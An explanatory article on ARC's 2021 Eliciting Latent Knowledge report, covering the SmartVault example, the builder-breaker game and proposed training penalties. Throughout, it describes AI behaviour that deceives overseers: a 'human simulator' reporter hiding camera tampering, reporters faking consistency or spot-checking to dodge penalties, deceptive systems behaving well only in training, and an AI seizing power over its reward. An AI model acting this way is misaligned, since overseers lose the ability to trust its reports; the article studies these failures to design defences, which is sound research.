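# Eliciting latent knowledge, from ARC's 2021 report to heuristic explanations

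## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world when the people overseeing it cannot check the answer. The knowledge is "latent" because the system uses it internally to do its task, but it may not appear in the output. ELK is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend.

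The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on the theory of alignment, gave the problem its current name and form in December 2021, when ARC was less than a year old. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Early in 2022, ARC's job advert *ARC is hiring!* listed a research staff of two, Christiano and Mark Xu. They wrote the founding report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), with Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The three wanted a training method that would keep working however capable the model became and however it worked internally. They therefore rejected any method for which they could describe a counterexample, which they define as a single coherent scenario, even an unlikely one, in which the method fails.

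### The SmartVault

The running example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work all the actuators, so trains an AI to do it.

The core of that AI is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might perform, and forecasts what the camera would then show. People judge which forecasts look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many possible action sequences, and the vault carries out one whose forecast scores well. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions themselves, and the best defence against a clever burglar may be too intricate for a person to follow.

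The score, however, depends only on the footage. An action sequence that keeps the diamond safe produces footage of a diamond on a pedestal, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a false image in front of the camera. The search may therefore select either kind of sequence.

The vault's owner could install more cameras, perhaps watching one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't rely on it, because a more capable system might find plans that fool all the sensors at once. They also think there is something unstable about adding sensors forever to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. The owner could also refuse to use any system that picks incomprehensible plans by their predicted results. Here Christiano and colleagues worry about competition, because someone will build such systems if they work very well.

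ARC's approach starts from the observation that the predictor must somehow have taken a complicated burglary into account to forecast correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond afterward. So the predictor contains the information that the diamond is gone, which the owner would understand at once. An honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even without learning how the trick worked.

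### Two reporters that agree wherever anyone can check

The developers attach a second output component, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The natural way to train it is on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, its plans are simple enough for people to follow, and any sensor tampering is so clumsy that everyone notices. People label these cases with the right answers, and the developers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when the plans get harder to follow.

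At least two quite different reporters fit such data. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor has worked out is true. A human simulator answers what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, they respond like this:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
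| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The thief gives up | Diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The thief walks out with it | Empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| The thief tapes a bad photograph to the lens | An obvious fake | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| The thief tampers without leaving a sign | Diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last row separates the two, and it is no use for training, because the people writing the labels would get it wrong.

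To specify what each reporter computes, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts or quantities ("the diamond is in the room", "the voltage on this wire") and whose arrows show which depend on which. Each node has a probability for each of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Inference means fixing some nodes at observed values and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. The human uses a net with different nodes to infer what happened from the whole video.

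Write $v_1$ for the first part of the video, $a$ for the actions, $z$ for the state of the predictor's net after inference, and $v_2(z)$ for the video it forecasts. Let $T(z)$ be the correct translation of that state into the human's nodes, and $H(v_1, a, v_2)$ the state that the human's own inference reaches from the footage. Both reporters finish by reading the answer to a question $q$ off the human's nodes:

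- direct translator: $\text{answer}_q(T(z))$
- human simulator: $\text{answer}_q(H(v_1, a, v_2(z)))$

Translation can take some work. The human might have one node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. $T$ must search these points for the diamond, then look up which of the human's categories covers its location. The simulator avoids this work by extracting only the video and the actions from the predictor's state. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short post announcing the work, describes learning to map between the two models of the world as the core difficulty.

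The two formulas agree whenever a person watching the footage would be right about the nodes that matter for $q$. The training set contains only cases of that kind, so the two reporters get the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss, could produce either one. If it produces the simulator, the owner still can't detect a plan that fools the camera, because the reporter will also say that nothing is wrong.

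An appendix works out the same contrast in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor uses these rules and assigns a probability $P(w)$ to each possible history $w$ of the grid. Humans see only counts of live cells in large blocks, and from these they infer objects, such as one of size five that drifts diagonally. The direct translator finds the probability that this object is at a given place and time by adding up $P(w)$ over all histories with the right pattern of cells there. The simulator works out which counts a human would see in each history, and reports the sum of $P(w) \cdot P_{\text{human}}(\text{object} \mid \text{counts in } w)$. This version makes the example of the diamond and cameras precise, and the two reporters still give different answers when the counts are misleading.

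Real networks are surely messier than Bayes nets, as Christiano and colleagues grant. They argue that a method meant to work for any predictor has to work for one that uses a Bayes net, which is hard to dispute under the worst-case standard. They also doubt that messiness would make honesty any easier to train, but this is more of a guess.

### When the labels contain mistakes

With perfect labels, the direct translator and the simulator have the same loss, but labeling mistakes can favor the simulator. Suppose people label a thousand cases and are tricked in one of them. The direct translator contradicts that label, while the simulator reproduces it and ends up with the lower loss. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains that after one wrong label, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the data, while "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth"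 still does. The simulator gains this advantage from systematic mistakes, the kind a good model of human beings would predict. A random slip of the finger raises both reporters' loss by the same amount.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had treated errors in human labels as a central obstacle, arguing that the best available predictor of a person's labels will always run through a model of the person. Christiano and colleagues put the problem in an appendix, partly because they see several ways to reduce the error rate. The loss could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that honest answers aren't penalised for failing to match arbitrary quirks of human phrasing. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could then leave the doubtful cases unlabelled. Developers could also look for the few data points with an outsized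 influence on the reporter's behaviour, and relabel or discard them.

The other reason to postpone the problem of labelling errors is that even perfect labels don't break the tie, so something else in training has to favour the translator. That preference will withstand a few mistakes, but we can't say how clean the data must be until we know how strong the preference is. A learner that needs only 10,000 examples, for instance, can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. This seems a fair reason to wait, but a reporter that needs a great deal of data would still require very accurate labels, and ARC considers error rates as low as one in a billion.

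### What would count as a solution

The formal statement begins with an "unaligned benchmark", the model a developer would train without regard for honesty, along with its architecture, loss function and training procedure. A solution to ELK supplies a modified architecture that can also answer a question $Q$ in natural language, and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The resulting model must run in about the same time as the benchmark and do about as well at the original task. When asked $Q$, it must not give an answer $A$ that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer $A'$.

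The limits on resources address the worry about competition. If an honest vault took a hundred times the computing power, everyone would have a reason to build one that wasn't honest. The condition on answers is weaker than requiring accuracy. If a thief's trick also deceives the predictor, the reporter may say that the diamond is safe without this counting as a failure of ELK, because the predictor had no better knowledge to elicit.

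The problem depends on what "knows" means, which Christiano and colleagues don't define. Instead, they give a test for use in arguments, which requires anyone who says a method fails to describe a case where the model understands the question, its answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and it knows the answer is wrong. The typical sign that a model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

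A longer checklist spells this out, with roughly these conditions in the diamond case. The question concerns a real object, and "yes" and "no" describe very different situations. The diamond's location has visible effects that people roughly understand. The model can predict how people talk about diamonds, including hypothetical ones, and it answers correctly when people can tell whether it is right. Some feature of its computation reliably tracks the diamond's location, and its forecasts are good because of that tracking. On the disputed input, its output scores clearly better in the actual world, where the diamond is gone, than it would in some counterfactual world where the diamond stayed. This last condition is hard to meet if the tampering is flawless, because the footage could look identical in both worlds, so a critic would have to choose the counterfactual carefully.

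The authors do not claim that knowledge requires every item, only that a case with all of them is strong evidence against a method. People still have to judge each case. This is a limitation, because a proposed solution can survive attack but nobody can prove it correct against the problem as stated. It mattered little in 2021, because the human simulator reports no theft even when the predictor has modelled one in detail, and we can call that a failure without a theory of knowledge.

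### The narrow version

"Narrow" ELK is deliberately limited to questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. One such question is whether someone has stolen the diamond and left a fake in its place. If the diamond's carbon atoms were instead replaced one at a time over many years, there would be no clear answer to whether it was still the same diamond, so either answer from the reporter is acceptable.

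In a stranger example, a man named Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Asked for a random number, he says "7", and the machines influenced his choice. Under narrow ELK, the reporter may attribute this to chance, because the human had no better explanation anyway. But if Bob says the capital of France is Paris after a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, "He learned it in school" is false, and the reporter must not say it. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that can distinguish the ordinary causal story behind a reassuring picture from every other story that would produce the same picture, even if it doesn't explain the other story.

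They think there is a good chance that this modest ability would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They argue that people need an AI to keep them safe and preserve their options, not to judge what a good future looks like, which people can work out later. In the proposed scheme, a person uses narrow questions to choose which near-future version of themselves (or which other person) to trust with decisions. That person chooses the next, and so on, until someone far down the chain is wise enough to judge the long-run results.

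The weak point of the narrow version is manipulation too subtle to notice. ARC's 2021 report gives the example of a ten-second advertisement designed so brilliantly that it leads a viewer five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any stage, so narrow questions do not expose the manipulation. The report suggests comparing many futures that looked equally good beforehand, such as those in which the viewer saw a different advertisement. In nearly all of them the viewer has no interest in paperclips, so the future in which they do stands out. The report notes that making this comparison precise raises many complications, so the case that the narrow version is sufficient depends partly on a second idea that was unfinished.

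### Why ARC put this problem first

Alignment researchers often divide their subject into outer alignment, which is finding a training signal that would be safe for a powerful system to maximise, and inner alignment, which is making sure that training produces a system that really pursues it. Christiano and colleagues expected ELK to be a large part of solving outer alignment. They imagine an AI, Cakey, that developers reward for delicious cakes and that eventually seizes power to force people to give its cakes top marks. They hope instead to extract the skills and the picture of the world that Cakey would have acquired, and let people use them to score possible futures. But if that picture is unreadable, nobody could tell which futures contain living, healthy people. ELK is the problem of reading that picture, which they judged to be much of the difficulty in the plan.

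The link to inner alignment is looser. A deceptive system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards poses the same problem as the human simulator, because each can have the same loss as an honest model and differ from it only where nobody is checking. A method for favouring the honest model over the human simulator might also work against deceptive systems.

Researchers had studied versions of this problem before ARC's 2021 report. Some at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on ontology identification, the matching of an AI's concepts to human ones, and John Wentworth had posed a nearly equivalent problem, "the pointers problem". The report credits both. It adds a framing in terms of gradient descent and restricts the problem to unambiguous cases, so that people can agree on when a method has failed.

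Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about getting a long way by the end of 2022, either by coming much closer to a solution or by understanding clearly what makes the problem difficult. Under their method, the first outcome would be an algorithm that seemed to work on paper and was ready for testing. The second would be a test case on which every algorithm they could think of failed, and which undermined the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Christiano himself put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. He gave a 25% chance to major progress within a year that would change the whole picture, which is much lower than the shared optimism about 2022 might suggest.

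## The builder-breaker game and the training strategies it ruled out

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game. A builder proposes a strategy for training an honest reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a situation where it fails. In the SmartVault example, the builder proposed training on questions that people can answer with confidence, and the breaker responded with the human simulator.

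The 2021 report describes many more rounds, in which the builder first tries to improve the training data and then tries to penalise the simulator for how it computes its answers. Every strategy fails in the worst case, though some of the counterexamples are much less convincing than others.

### How a round goes

After the builder proposes a strategy, the breaker offers a test case, which specifies how the predictor works internally and how the people labelling the data reason. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can then object, either by asking for more detail until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would find the good reporter. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy, though they often get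 a chance first to revise the reporter they are aiming for, perhaps borrowing an idea from the bad one.

To win, the breaker needs a case in which the model clearly knows a better answer than the one it gives. If the breaker can only produce cases where people are unsure whether the answer is a mistake, the builder has made a lot of progress.

One consistent scenario is enough to defeat a strategy because the builder claims the strategy works for any predictor, however capable. The goal of the game is to find a strategy $s$ that is safe in every plausible world $w$. Christiano had described an earlier version of the method in *My research methodology* (2021), and a commenter there compares it to a technique from programming-language research. Researchers keep a list of counterexamples, look for an $s$ that handles all of them, then look for a new $w$ that defeats this $s$ and add it to the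 list. Each step requires finding only one thing, which is far easier than checking a claim about all worlds at once. In that field, a computer can sometimes establish that no further counterexample exists, but Christiano expects alignment researchers to end up, at best, with convincing arguments and some years of failing to find a plausible failure story.

Christiano and colleagues set such a demanding standard because they fear that a strategy suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterward, before anyone has time to develop another. A method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people is an obvious candidate for such a failure, which may come with little warning.

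In practice the players leave most things vague. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder supplies details only if the breaker is struggling. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal, expecting to be able to formalise it if asked. If nobody could make a vague counterexample precise, the researchers would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

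### Labels from someone who knows the trick

The simulator passed the first round because the training set contained only the judgments of people watching the footage. The builder therefore wants examples that a viewer would get wrong but where someone else knows what really happened. A trusted person could supply some by operating the vault by hand, trying to fool the viewers, and then writing the labels.

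Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An equally clever viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that imitates this viewer now gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. The operator's advantage can be very large. For example, an operator could encrypt a piece of text that an equally intelligent viewer would need an exponentially long time to recover.

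The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons better than the viewer but uses the same concepts. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. More generally, it does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net, given the footage that the predictor forecasts. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal after the operator's hack, it must have identified the vulnerability, so a reporter of similar ability should be able to identify it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. In both cases, the operator's labels no longer favour the direct translator over this reporter.

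The two reporters give different answers later, when a superhuman AI runs the vault. It might exploit a fact about transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, for physical reasons that no human understands. The human's net has no node for this, so no amount of inference in that net can find it. A human operator could stumble on the same sequence of actions by accident but would be as surprised by the result as any viewer, so predicting what the operator would say doesn't help.

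### Labels from people with better science

If the problem is that people lack some concepts, the builder can try to supply them. People learn about the world by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants might speed this up enough for human understanding to keep pace with the predictor. A well-informed operator could then set up tricks that the original human net can't represent, and label them correctly.

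The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. Several proposals try to deal with this, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Roughly, they train AI only on tasks that people can break into smaller and smaller parts until a person can check the smallest ones directly. Christiano and colleagues assume that some such proposal works. Christiano had spent a while looking for obstacles to these proposals, and he thought the most severe difficulties were those that remained under this assumption.

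The counterexample is that science and gradient descent may need different amounts of computation to acquire the same knowledge, because gradient descent keeps whatever improves the predictor's forecasts, while science proceeds by changes that somebody understands. Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a second model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second model could easily take much more computation to train.

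A solution to ELK may use only a little more computation than training the original model, so the bad reporter now does its best inference in the best net that people could reach within that limit. Its answers match every label, but it still misses an attack that relies on knowledge missing from the net. This counterexample depends entirely on the resource limit, so a builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues would accept that move but can't see how the builder would make the argument.

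### Imitative generalization

The builder's next idea is to let people use gradient descent to improve their own picture of the world. Imitative generalization is a proposal to search over changes that people could make to what they believe, and to pick the change that lets them predict the data best. It trains a model to forecast what a person, probably with AI assistants, would predict after adopting a given change. It also penalises changes that people find implausible. If $c$ is a change and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the observations, the search looks roughly for the $c$ that maximises

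$$\log P_H(c) + \sum_{i} \log P_H(x_i \mid c),$$

where $P_H(c)$ is how plausible people find the change and $P_H(x_i \mid c)$ is the probability they would give to an observation after adopting it. The result should be the best net available for the budget, and not merely the best one that science could reach. A person using that net could label cases that fool the previous bad reporter.

But the best net may not contain any nodes called "diamond" or "robber". It could also keep those nodes but change what they mean, which might be worse because people may not notice.

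*My research methodology* gives a story in which this happens. Suppose the best $c$ describes the world atom by atom and includes a short procedure for reading the video off the atoms. Adding a fact $d$, specifying which arrangement of atoms counts as a diamond, would make the hypothesis more specific, so $\log P_H(c, d)$ is lower than $\log P_H(c)$. It wouldn't improve the prediction of the video, since $c$ already gets that right. The search therefore leaves $d$ out, and people end up with excellent forecasts but no way to ask about diamonds.

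This story is inconsistent as first told, because the computer is part of the world and can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. Christiano was briefly relieved when he noticed this. He then changed the story so that the model reasons about some things by rough rules, while still using concepts that are lower-level than human ones or simply alien to them, and the same problem came back. This illustrates how the builder's objections work, since the breaker had to give up the most extreme version of the scenario but kept the part that caused the problem.

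### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues see some hope that people could understand a net they could never have discovered themselves, because understanding a model you already have can be much easier than inventing it. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and the program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the simulation running, we might locate ourselves in it within a few years. It might then be obvious how its parts correspond to ordinary objects.

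If people could recognise the right match, the developers could perhaps turn the method people use into a loss function and train a reporter with it. To do that, the developers would have to specify a method that works for any net the breaker might propose. Nobody needs to have time to carry it out, but it has to work given enough time. Without such a method, the builder is back to the original problem, where the search for a reporter may well return a human simulator.

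Christiano and colleagues call this ontology identification, their term for the special case of ELK in which the learned model does inference in a probabilistic model, that model corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. They find the textbook picture, in which an AI thinks in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects and fluids, helpful for making up examples but don't expect it to happen. An AI could also work at a higher level than people do, predicting society from strange principles about the spread of ideas without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch that people wouldn't describe as a difference of level. They point to the large language models of the time, whose internal computations were partly recognisable and partly not.

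ELK has at least one other major difficulty, which Christiano and colleagues call learned optimization. A predictor might train a smaller model while working on a forecast, and some of the relevant knowledge would then be in that model. A reporter could extract that knowledge by training an inner reporter, but nothing obvious stops the inner reporter from being a human simulator too. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside until they understood the simpler case better. They were very unsure how much they were leaving for later, and said that ontology identification could be 50% or 5% of what remained.

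### Penalising complexity

Since better data didn't separate the reporters, the builder turns to how they work internally. The developers can add a penalty to the loss,

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda R,$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ measures wrong answers, $R$ measures some undesirable feature of the reporter, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same $L_{\text{answers}}$, so whichever has the lower $R$ wins. The task is to find an $R$ that is always lower for the direct translator.

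A natural first strategy is to penalize the reporter for complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor. The developers could even train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need most of its model of people.

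The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The simulator's complexity depends on the human's net, so it does not change. The translator's complexity can grow as more layers separate human concepts from the predictor's, say from solid objects down to molecules, then atoms, then fields. In the report's Game of Life appendix, a person sees a moving object and knows a few rules about how it behaves. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules that people use grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator is the simpler reporter.

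This counterexample has a limit, because the physical world has only so many layers. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't very realistic. They suggest that a method that fails for a tidy Bayes net with more than $10^9$ parameters might work for a messy, realistic AI with up to $10^{12}$, because most of the messy system's parameters wouldn't belong to one big model of the world. That difference could matter a lot in practice, but it doesn't matter in a worst-case analysis.

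### Penalising computation time

The simulator has to run through a person's whole process of inference to answer even one question, while the translator looks up an answer that the predictor has already computed. A penalty on computation ought therefore to favour the translator, but again this can fail if the predictor is large enough. Suppose that simulating a person takes a fixed 1,000,000 units of computation per question, and that translation takes 10 units for every node in the predictor's net. The two take equal computation at $1{,}000{,}000 / 10 = 100{,}000$ nodes, and above that size the penalty favours the simulator.

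| Nodes in the predictor | Cost of translating | Cost of simulating | Cheaper reporter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |

Christiano and colleagues mention a predictor with $10^{13}$ nodes. At that size, with these made-up figures, the penalty for translation would be a hundred million times the penalty for simulation. Increasing $\lambda$ wouldn't help, since it doesn't change which reporter has the smaller penalty.

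The weakness of this counterexample is its assumption that the simulator uses a fixed amount of computation. A simulator that tries its best at inference may need more computation on hard cases, while the translator can reuse the inference that the predictor has already done. If hard training questions made the simulator use another 15 units of computation per node on top of its fixed million, the translator would use less than the simulator at every size. Exact inference about the real world is intractable in general, so there are plenty of hard problems.

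However, the breaker only needs the training problems to be fairly easy. A problem can also be hard without helping the translator. For example, nobody can read a well-encrypted message without the key, so both reporters could fail to answer a question about its contents. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer by human-style inference but easy by looking inside the predictor. Translation must also take less computation than any other way of avoiding that inference. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset with these properties. They said this counterexample offered much more hope than the ones before it.

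### Penalising late information

The predictor forecasts the video at the very end of its computation, so a reporter that uses the forecast to say where the diamond is looks rather suspicious. The developers could penalize a reporter for all the computation the predictor did to produce whatever the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. If they penalized only the predictor's computation, a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work itself.

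A thief might take the diamond and put up a fake screen that later rips in view of the camera. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because a person's belief depends on it.

Penalizing computation may not rule out a bad reporter, because some facts about what people will believe are available early. Under the penalty, a reporter gains from stopping as soon as it has a good argument for an answer. The translator would stop once it found an argument that the diamond will be safe. A bad reporter would stop once it found an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. The bad reporter can finish sooner, and it makes no mistakes in training if people are always right about the training examples.

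It fails with a thief who tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the theft is still undecided, but people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe. The bad reporter answers "yes" at that moment and skips the rest of the computation. This is worse than the ordinary simulator in one way, because the penalty itself rewards the shortcut.

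### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might tell whether a diamond is in the room by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give gibberish with a predictor where those nodes meant something else. The simulator reads only the nodes for the video and the actions, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

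The argument for the penalty is based on description length. If you know how people think and how to translate between their concepts and the predictor's, you already know a good deal about the predictor. The translator's parameters can therefore also help describe the predictor, so the predictor and translator together might take fewer parameters to describe than the predictor and simulator. Counting predictors directly is impossible, so the proposed algorithm uses gradient descent to look for a simpler predictor that still gives plausible answers with the same reporter. Finding one is evidence that the reporter isn't specific enough.

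The breaker's reporter stores a description of the real predictor and makes a random spot check against it before each answer. If the check fails, the reporter answers with nonsense. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the human simulator. It avoids the penalty because it works with only one predictor, and the check takes hardly any computation. The stored description adds little complexity if the predictor is easy to describe. Even an enormous predictor can be easy to describe, because a few physical laws can govern a vast number of atoms.

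The builder might object that a predictor must also know what the world contains, including people and their psychology, and that nobody can describe all of this briefly. Christiano and colleagues doubt this saves the strategy, because the simulator contains the same information about people and compresses that part of the predictor just as well. They don't consider the question completely settled.

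### Penalising inconsistency across inputs

Answers that each look reasonable can look odd when compared. Two plans might be almost the same, except that tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, a person comparing its answers has reason to suspect that the reporter is a simulator.

An appendix gives a subtler case. A thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some plans contain an innocent-looking step, $X$, which repeatedly accesses one location in memory. The predictor has learned that $X$ can help corrupt the camera, and assigns a 49% chance to tampering given $X$. People can see $X$ but don't understand its importance, so they put the chance at 1%. Both assign a 1% chance to the vault really protecting the diamond. The probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50% for the predictor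 and about 2% for people.

The simulator takes the predictor's 50% and divides it between explanations as a human would. A person who sees an apparently safe diamond considers tampering and successful protection equally likely, so the simulator reports a 25% chance of each. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the footage, but if the two events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and about 0.5% for both if the two are independent. The developers can look for the simulator's unnatural negative correlation and penalise it.

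To avoid the penalty, a reporter has to give consistent answers across inputs it hasn't seen together, and honesty might be the easiest policy to compute that does this. In a related result from complexity theory, a weak verifier can check much more by questioning two provers that can't communicate than by questioning one.

The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to look consistent. It could start with the simulator's answers, find correlations that a checker would consider suspicious, and push them in the opposite direction without changing what people expect to see. Finding where people's predictions are wrong seems to require running the predictor on many inputs, but a much smaller model might reveal the same errors. If that model is twice the size of the human's net and the predictor is $10^{12}$ times the size of the human's net, this reporter can run the small model many times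 and still use less computation than the translator.

It is less clear whether such cheating is always possible. Christiano and colleagues suspect it is, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, and people normally also need some preference for simple explanations to find it. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may give honesty a large advantage.

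### What seemed worth pursuing

The penalties on computation and inconsistency were the most promising, especially in combination. They could help even if a fully honest reporter didn't have the lowest penalty. If the reporter with the lowest penalty has to do some direct translation internally, along with other tricks, then training has still found a way to translate. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people could use imitative generalization to find the translator and the tricks separately, then discard the tricks. They thought better penalties had less than a 50% chance of getting them to this point.

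The penalty on fitting many predictors also looked promising where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which ARC thought was the usual case. For a very simple predictor, ARC suggested using consistency to shorten the description of the reporter as well. Instead of storing a full definition of diamonds, a reporter might contain a few facts about them (they are rare, hard and sparkly) and search for whatever in the predictor fits those facts. The difficulty is setting up the search so that it doesn't find the human simulator.

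ARC was most excited by the idea of asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor contains matching structure, while a simulator's are consistent because it has searched for a story that people would accept. ARC admitted that the proposal was vague and couldn't yet say what a "reason" is in general, but of these ideas it is the closest to ARC's later work on formal explanations.

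ARC also described what it would do if someone handed it a powerful AI with too little time to prepare. It would train many reporters, with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Even a minority warning deserves attention because, in all the failures ARC had studied, the reporter tends to tell people what they would have believed anyway. This argument no longer holds if the developers train some reporters to disagree just for variety. The fallback would also fail by ARC's own standard, since every reporter might be a simulator.

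Christiano and colleagues first thought that the main difficulty of ELK was finding any loss that favours the translator over the simulator. By the end of these rounds, several penalties seemed able to do that in the simplest cases, and it was no longer clear to them that any fundamental obstacle existed. This view was fairly optimistic, given how many strategies had failed. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* stated that every strategy ARC had thought of so far had a counterexample, which might or might not come up in practice.

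### Is the worst case the right test?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges on its website that its method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. The method is fast, however, because researchers can reject most ideas on paper without building anything. Christiano and colleagues add that the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the problems that concern them, and that the time between the first useful experiments and the need for a solution could be short. Speed seems a strong reason to use the method for generating and sorting ideas, but the argument about weak models becomes less convincing as models improve.

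*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* recommends the game for alignment problems in general. In the comments, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that the game pushes people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Turner's example is a network that first learns from ordinary data and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond. The network could in principle learn to care about the reward process, but Turner conjectures that it won't be modelling its own training in any detail at that stage, and that the early updates may attach to its concept of a diamond. A builder who gives up on simple reinforcement learning as soon as the breaker mentions the reward process would never find out whether that conjecture is right.

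The post's author replied that the builder can argue that a counterexample is unlikely and can test an assumption. This defence works for the post's version of the game, which allows conclusions about probabilities, but it is weaker for ARC's version, where any consistent scenario defeats a strategy, however improbable it is. The post does correct a common misreading, though. A breaker who says that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal isn't predicting that it will, and could object just as well to a plan that relied on the AI doing so.

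A related objection is that no real network is a Bayes net or a simulation of physics. Christiano replies in *My research methodology* that powerful models will probably do some things that resemble logical deduction or probabilistic inference, and that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. This argument is persuasive for techniques that have to work on the whole model, but less so for a technique that needs only one readable part, such as a reliable internal signal for tampering.

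Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the general method but found it hard to tell when a failure story is good enough. He gave one that seems to defeat any proposal, in which the designers overlooked some situation, the model learned a rule that works everywhere except there, and then the situation arose. Christiano said he starts from stories like this but then asks what the rule is, why training would find it, and why it leads to disaster. He adds detail until he hits a contradiction or is convinced he could fill in the rest. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah still didn't feel able to reproduce his judgments. The game is therefore less like checking a proof than its rules suggest, at least for people who don't share Christiano's intuitions.

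Wei Dai, who had become more pessimistic because of the history of cryptography, asked why Christiano hadn't. Cryptographers have precise definitions and security proofs, yet real systems still fail. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the possible attacks on a real system quite easily, and that failures tend to happen because people don't give security enough priority. He also thought the analogy was imperfect, because alignment is mostly about not creating an adversary in the first place. But he said he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where careful analyses had been subtly wrong.

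*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that people have several different reasons for assuming the worst and often mix them up. ARC has at least two. It wants methods that will work whatever future models turn out to be like, and it finds extreme cases easier to think about, which a commenter on the post also considers a major advantage. That ease is a good reason to start with extreme cases, but not to abandon a strategy that fails only in them. ARC's strict rule therefore has to rest on the fear that such cases could really occur and that nobody would have time to respond.

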